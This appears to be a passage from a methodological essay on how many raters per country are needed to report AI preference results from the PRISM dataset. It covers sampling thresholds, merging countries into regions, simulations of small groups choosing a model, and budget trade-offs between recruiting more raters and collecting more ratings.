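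A limit on width is closer to what readers care about than a minimum number, but it has a side effect. Of the two countries with 35 raters, only the one with a lopsided result gets into print. A reader of many such figures would conclude that small samples come from countries with strong preferences. The relative limit adds a further oddity when people choose between two models. The 80% who prefer A pass, but the 20% who prefer B fail, although both figures come from the same 35 answers. (Parker and colleagues would publish the 80% with a footnote about the 20%.)

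Both problems disappear if the researcher calculates the width for an even split, whatever the raters answered, and skips the relative limit. The width limit then becomes a fixed minimum of about 47 effective raters. For mean scores, which the NCHS standard does not cover, the minimum is

(1.96 × standard deviation of raters' averages / acceptable margin)²

With a standard deviation of 20 points and a margin of 5, that is 62 raters.

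The thresholds are conventions. For fact sheets on Asian Americans, Pew Research Center required 200 respondents per group. For rates, such as deaths per 100,000 people, *Evaluation of the National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards* (2023) gives a minimum of 10 and a relative width of up to 160%. Choosing a threshold before seeing the results matters more than which threshold a researcher chooses.

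Thresholds of this kind don't account for who took part. Pew Research Center's *Polling methods are changing, but reporting the views of Asian Americans remains a challenge* describes a 2012 survey of 3,511 Asian Americans in which 60% of people who answered in English supported keeping abortion legal in most or all cases, compared with 35% of people who answered in an Asian language. It also reports that about a third of Asian American adults do not speak English very well. If that third answered like the people interviewed in Asian languages, an English-only poll would overstate support by about 8 points, however many people it reached. PRISM's English requirement creates the same risk in countries where few people are fluent in English.

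### The case against withholding

Pew withholds very imprecise figures because they can give readers a false sense of certainty. The usual objection is that withholding makes small groups disappear from the results. Good Morning America's *Why Asian Americans often appear underrepresented in polling and research* describes how almost 20 million Asian Americans can seem invisible in national polls and medical research.

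The objection is stronger for preference data. Pew's threshold would remove every PRISM country in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A developer who still has to choose a default for Mexico would probably use the average for the whole dataset, and 42% of the participants in that dataset were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. Withholding the Mexican figure would therefore leave Mexicans with a default based largely on the preferences of people from other countries.

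A researcher who withholds a country's figure can still list the country. A table row that reads "Norway, 15 raters, too few to report" shows readers where there are few raters, and NCHS similarly requires a footnote for each figure it withholds. Releasing the individual ratings, as PRISM does, also lets others pool them.

Privacy is a separate reason to withhold a country's results. In the 23 countries with one PRISM rater, the "national average" is one person's opinion. During recruitment, Kirk and colleagues did not balance some national samples by gender because so few workers were eligible that doing so could have compromised participants' privacy.

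### Merging countries

Merging groups gives a larger sample, and Parker and colleagues suggest considering it even when the separate groups meet the minimum. But a merged figure describes only the people who took part, and its label often covers many more people. The table breaks down the participants under each of PRISM's regional labels by country of birth.

| Label | Raters | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
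| Middle East | 50 | 47 from Israel, two from Turkey, one from Kuwait |
| Northern America without the US | 50 | all from Canada |
| Africa | 118 | 91 from South Africa, 19 from Nigeria, eight others |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | 69 from Mexico, 63 from Chile, 14 others |
| Oceania | 130 | 65 from Australia, 64 from New Zealand, one from Tonga |
| Asia without the Middle East | 60 | 15 countries and territories, at most nine raters each |

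Israelis make up 94% of the Middle East group, so merging barely increases the sample. It mainly replaces the accurate label "Israel" with "Middle East", which also covers Iran and Saudi Arabia, where none of the raters were born. If countries in the region typically lie 5 points from the regional average, Israel's true share will typically differ from another country's by about 7 points, no matter how many Israelis are recruited.

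A merged group's results also depend on the proportions within it. Pew notes that its figures for Asian Americans reflect the views of Chinese, Indian and Filipino Americans more than those of Pakistani or Laotian Americans, because the first three groups are larger. An average over the whole population should at least do that. PRISM's proportions instead follow its recruitment quotas. Weighting its Latin American raters by population would not help, because the single Brazilian rater would then carry about a third of the weight.

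A merged group can also be large enough to report but too varied to be useful. Non-Christian faiths make up about 5% of Pew's typical survey, or roughly 500 people. Pew doesn't report them as a single "Other faiths" category, because results for a group that contains Hindus, Unitarians and Yoruba would rarely be informative.

Cultural zones group countries by values instead of location. The Latin American zone that Saakyan and colleagues use includes the Philippines as well as Guatemala. These zones predicted PRISM's safety ratings better than chance, but explained only 1.4% of the variance between raters. Saakyan and colleagues did not compare zones with geographic regions, so their results do not show that zones are a better way to merge countries.

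Zone labels can also mislead. In the PRISM analysis, the interval for "West and South Asia" is slightly narrower than the one for Catholic Europe, which suggests that the zone has at least as many raters (roughly 145). But PRISM has only 110 raters born in Asia, even counting the Middle East, so the zone seems to include many people born on other continents.

Coarser groups hide more of the differences between countries. Saakyan and colleagues warn that their four quadrants can put very different countries together, such as those in the Confucian and Orthodox European zones. In PRISM, safety scores were about 5 points lower among Confucian raters than among Orthodox European raters. If that gap is real, an average of the two would describe neither zone well, but with so few raters the gap could be noise.

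The simplest safeguard is to name a merged group after its members. A group of raters from Mexico and Chile should be labelled "Mexico and Chile" rather than "Latin America", because the sample covers only those two countries. If nearly all the raters come from one country, the estimate should be labelled with that country's name.

### Choosing a model from 10, 20, 50 or 100 people

Publishing a noisy figure matters most when someone acts on it. In PRISM's third case study, Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group choosing a language model for everyone else. Ideally, they would have trained a new model on each group's feedback, but they approximated this by letting each group pick one of the 21 existing models:

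1. Draw 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the census-balanced American sample, or 100 people from only its men, its White members or its members aged 45 and over.
2. Average each person's opening scores for each model, then average across people, and choose the model with the highest mean.
3. Record how the whole American sample rated that model, and how women and non-binary people, non-White people and people under 45 rated it.
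4. Repeat with new draws to see how the results vary.

They also ran a version that replaced scores with choices, measured by how often people picked a model when they saw it.

Smaller groups tended to choose worse models for the whole sample. For any level of satisfaction, a larger group appeared at least as likely as a smaller one to choose a model that reached it. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the American sample as a whole than mixed groups of 100 did.

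Groups of 100 White people seemed to do slightly better for the whole sample than mixed groups did, but non-White people were worse off. A good average can therefore hide a loss for a minority, just as a global average can hide a loss for a small country.

The British sample gave similar results, as did a version that filled in scores for models people had not seen. Kirk and colleagues caution that the subgroups are small, so some differences may be noise. The simulation also cannot show whether groups chose differently because their tastes differed or because they asked about different things.

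### When a general figure is safer

The simulation compares large and small groups from the same population. A developer with few raters in a country could instead use the ranking from all the other countries. A simple calculation shows when that is better.

Suppose the 21 models' general scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and people's scores for any one model have a standard deviation of 25. A country's own tastes then move each model's score up or down, typically by either 2 or 5 points. If the developer picks the model with the highest mean among the country's raters, its true score there will exceed the average model's by about

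1.89 × true variance / √(true variance + sampling variance)

where 1.89 is how far the best of 21 random draws typically lies above their mean, in standard deviations. In PRISM, a sample of ten people provides about six raters per model, so the sampling variance is 625 / 6, or 104. If local tastes move scores by 2 points, the true variance is 25 + 4 = 29, and the gain is 4.7 points.

| The developer chooses by | Gain if local tastes move scores by 2 points | Gain if they move scores by 5 points |
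|---|---|---|
| 10 local raters | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| 20 local raters | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| 50 local raters | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| 100 local raters | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| The general ranking | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Perfect local knowledge | 10.2 | 13.4 |

A country needs more than 200 local raters for its own ranking to be more accurate than the general one if local tastes differ little, but only 20 if they differ a lot. This comparison assumes that the general ranking is precise and comes from a fair mix of countries. A pooled estimate would usually be more accurate than either ranking because it uses both sources.

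Country figures are most useful on questions where countries clearly disagree, such as everyday norms. On PRISM's safety scores, where the differences seem small, a country figure based on 15 people is more likely to mislead than an overall figure.

The decision also depends on the harm each kind of mistake could do. If a developer makes a chatbot stricter in Norway because 15 people gave it low safety scores, the chatbot may refuse harmless requests from everyone there. But if four of five local raters find an answer deeply offensive, a figure merged across countries could easily hide the problem. The sensible response is to show that answer to more people from the country before changing anything.

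### More raters or more ratings

Recruiting more people is the only option that adds information about the country, and a fixed budget usually yields more information when spent on new raters than on more ratings from the same ones. Suppose recruiting a person costs £2 and collecting each rating costs £0.16. A rater who gives 50 ratings then costs £10, close to PRISM's average of £9.90. The table shows what £500 buys when the true share is near 50% and the intraclass correlation is 0.2.

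| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 112 | 2,800 | ±8.9 points |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | ±6.4 points |
| 100 | 18 | 1,800 | ±4.8 points |
| 160 | 7 | 1,120 | ±4.3 points |

The last design collects 60% fewer ratings than the first but halves the margin of error. The best number of ratings per person is

√((cost of recruiting a person / cost of a rating) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

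or about seven here. People who are harder to reach justify more ratings each. NORC (2025), a research organization at the University of Chicago, puts the cost of representing Asian Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders accurately at eight times the usual amount, partly because of translation. If recruiting cost eight times as much in this example, the best number would rise to 20.

PRISM could have recruited more raters in some countries, but others had too few eligible workers. Portugal's seven raters came from a pool of thousands, and recruiting 93 more would have cost about £920. Besides the United States and the United Kingdom, 26 countries had at least 100 eligible workers. Bringing all 26 up to 100 raters would have cost about £18,600, compared with £14,850 for the whole study. But some would have fallen short. Switzerland, for example, had only 104 eligible workers, and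 not all of them would have taken part. Norway had 59, enough to meet the NCHS minimum but not Pew's. Asia outside Israel had 32 in total, so recruiting more raters there would have required another platform and probably other languages.

### What a report must state

CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide for users of a national health survey, tells analysts to check the sample size, effective sample size, design effect and interval width before relying on a figure. Readers of a country-level preference need most of the same information, along with some details specific to rating studies:

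- **Raters per country:** the number of people, how the study defined their country, and how many came from each country in a merged group. Include the countries without a published figure and the rule for withholding them.
- **Recruitment:** the platform, language, dates, quotas and eligibility rules.
- **Weights:** the characteristics used, the source of the population totals and any cap on the weights.
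- **Effective sample size:** the value after allowing for both repeated ratings and unequal weights.
- **Intervals:** the method, and whether it treats raters, items or both as samples. For a pooled estimate, also give the weight on the country's own data.
- **Number of comparisons:** every country, model, measure and subgroup that the researchers examined, including those they left out, and any correction they applied.
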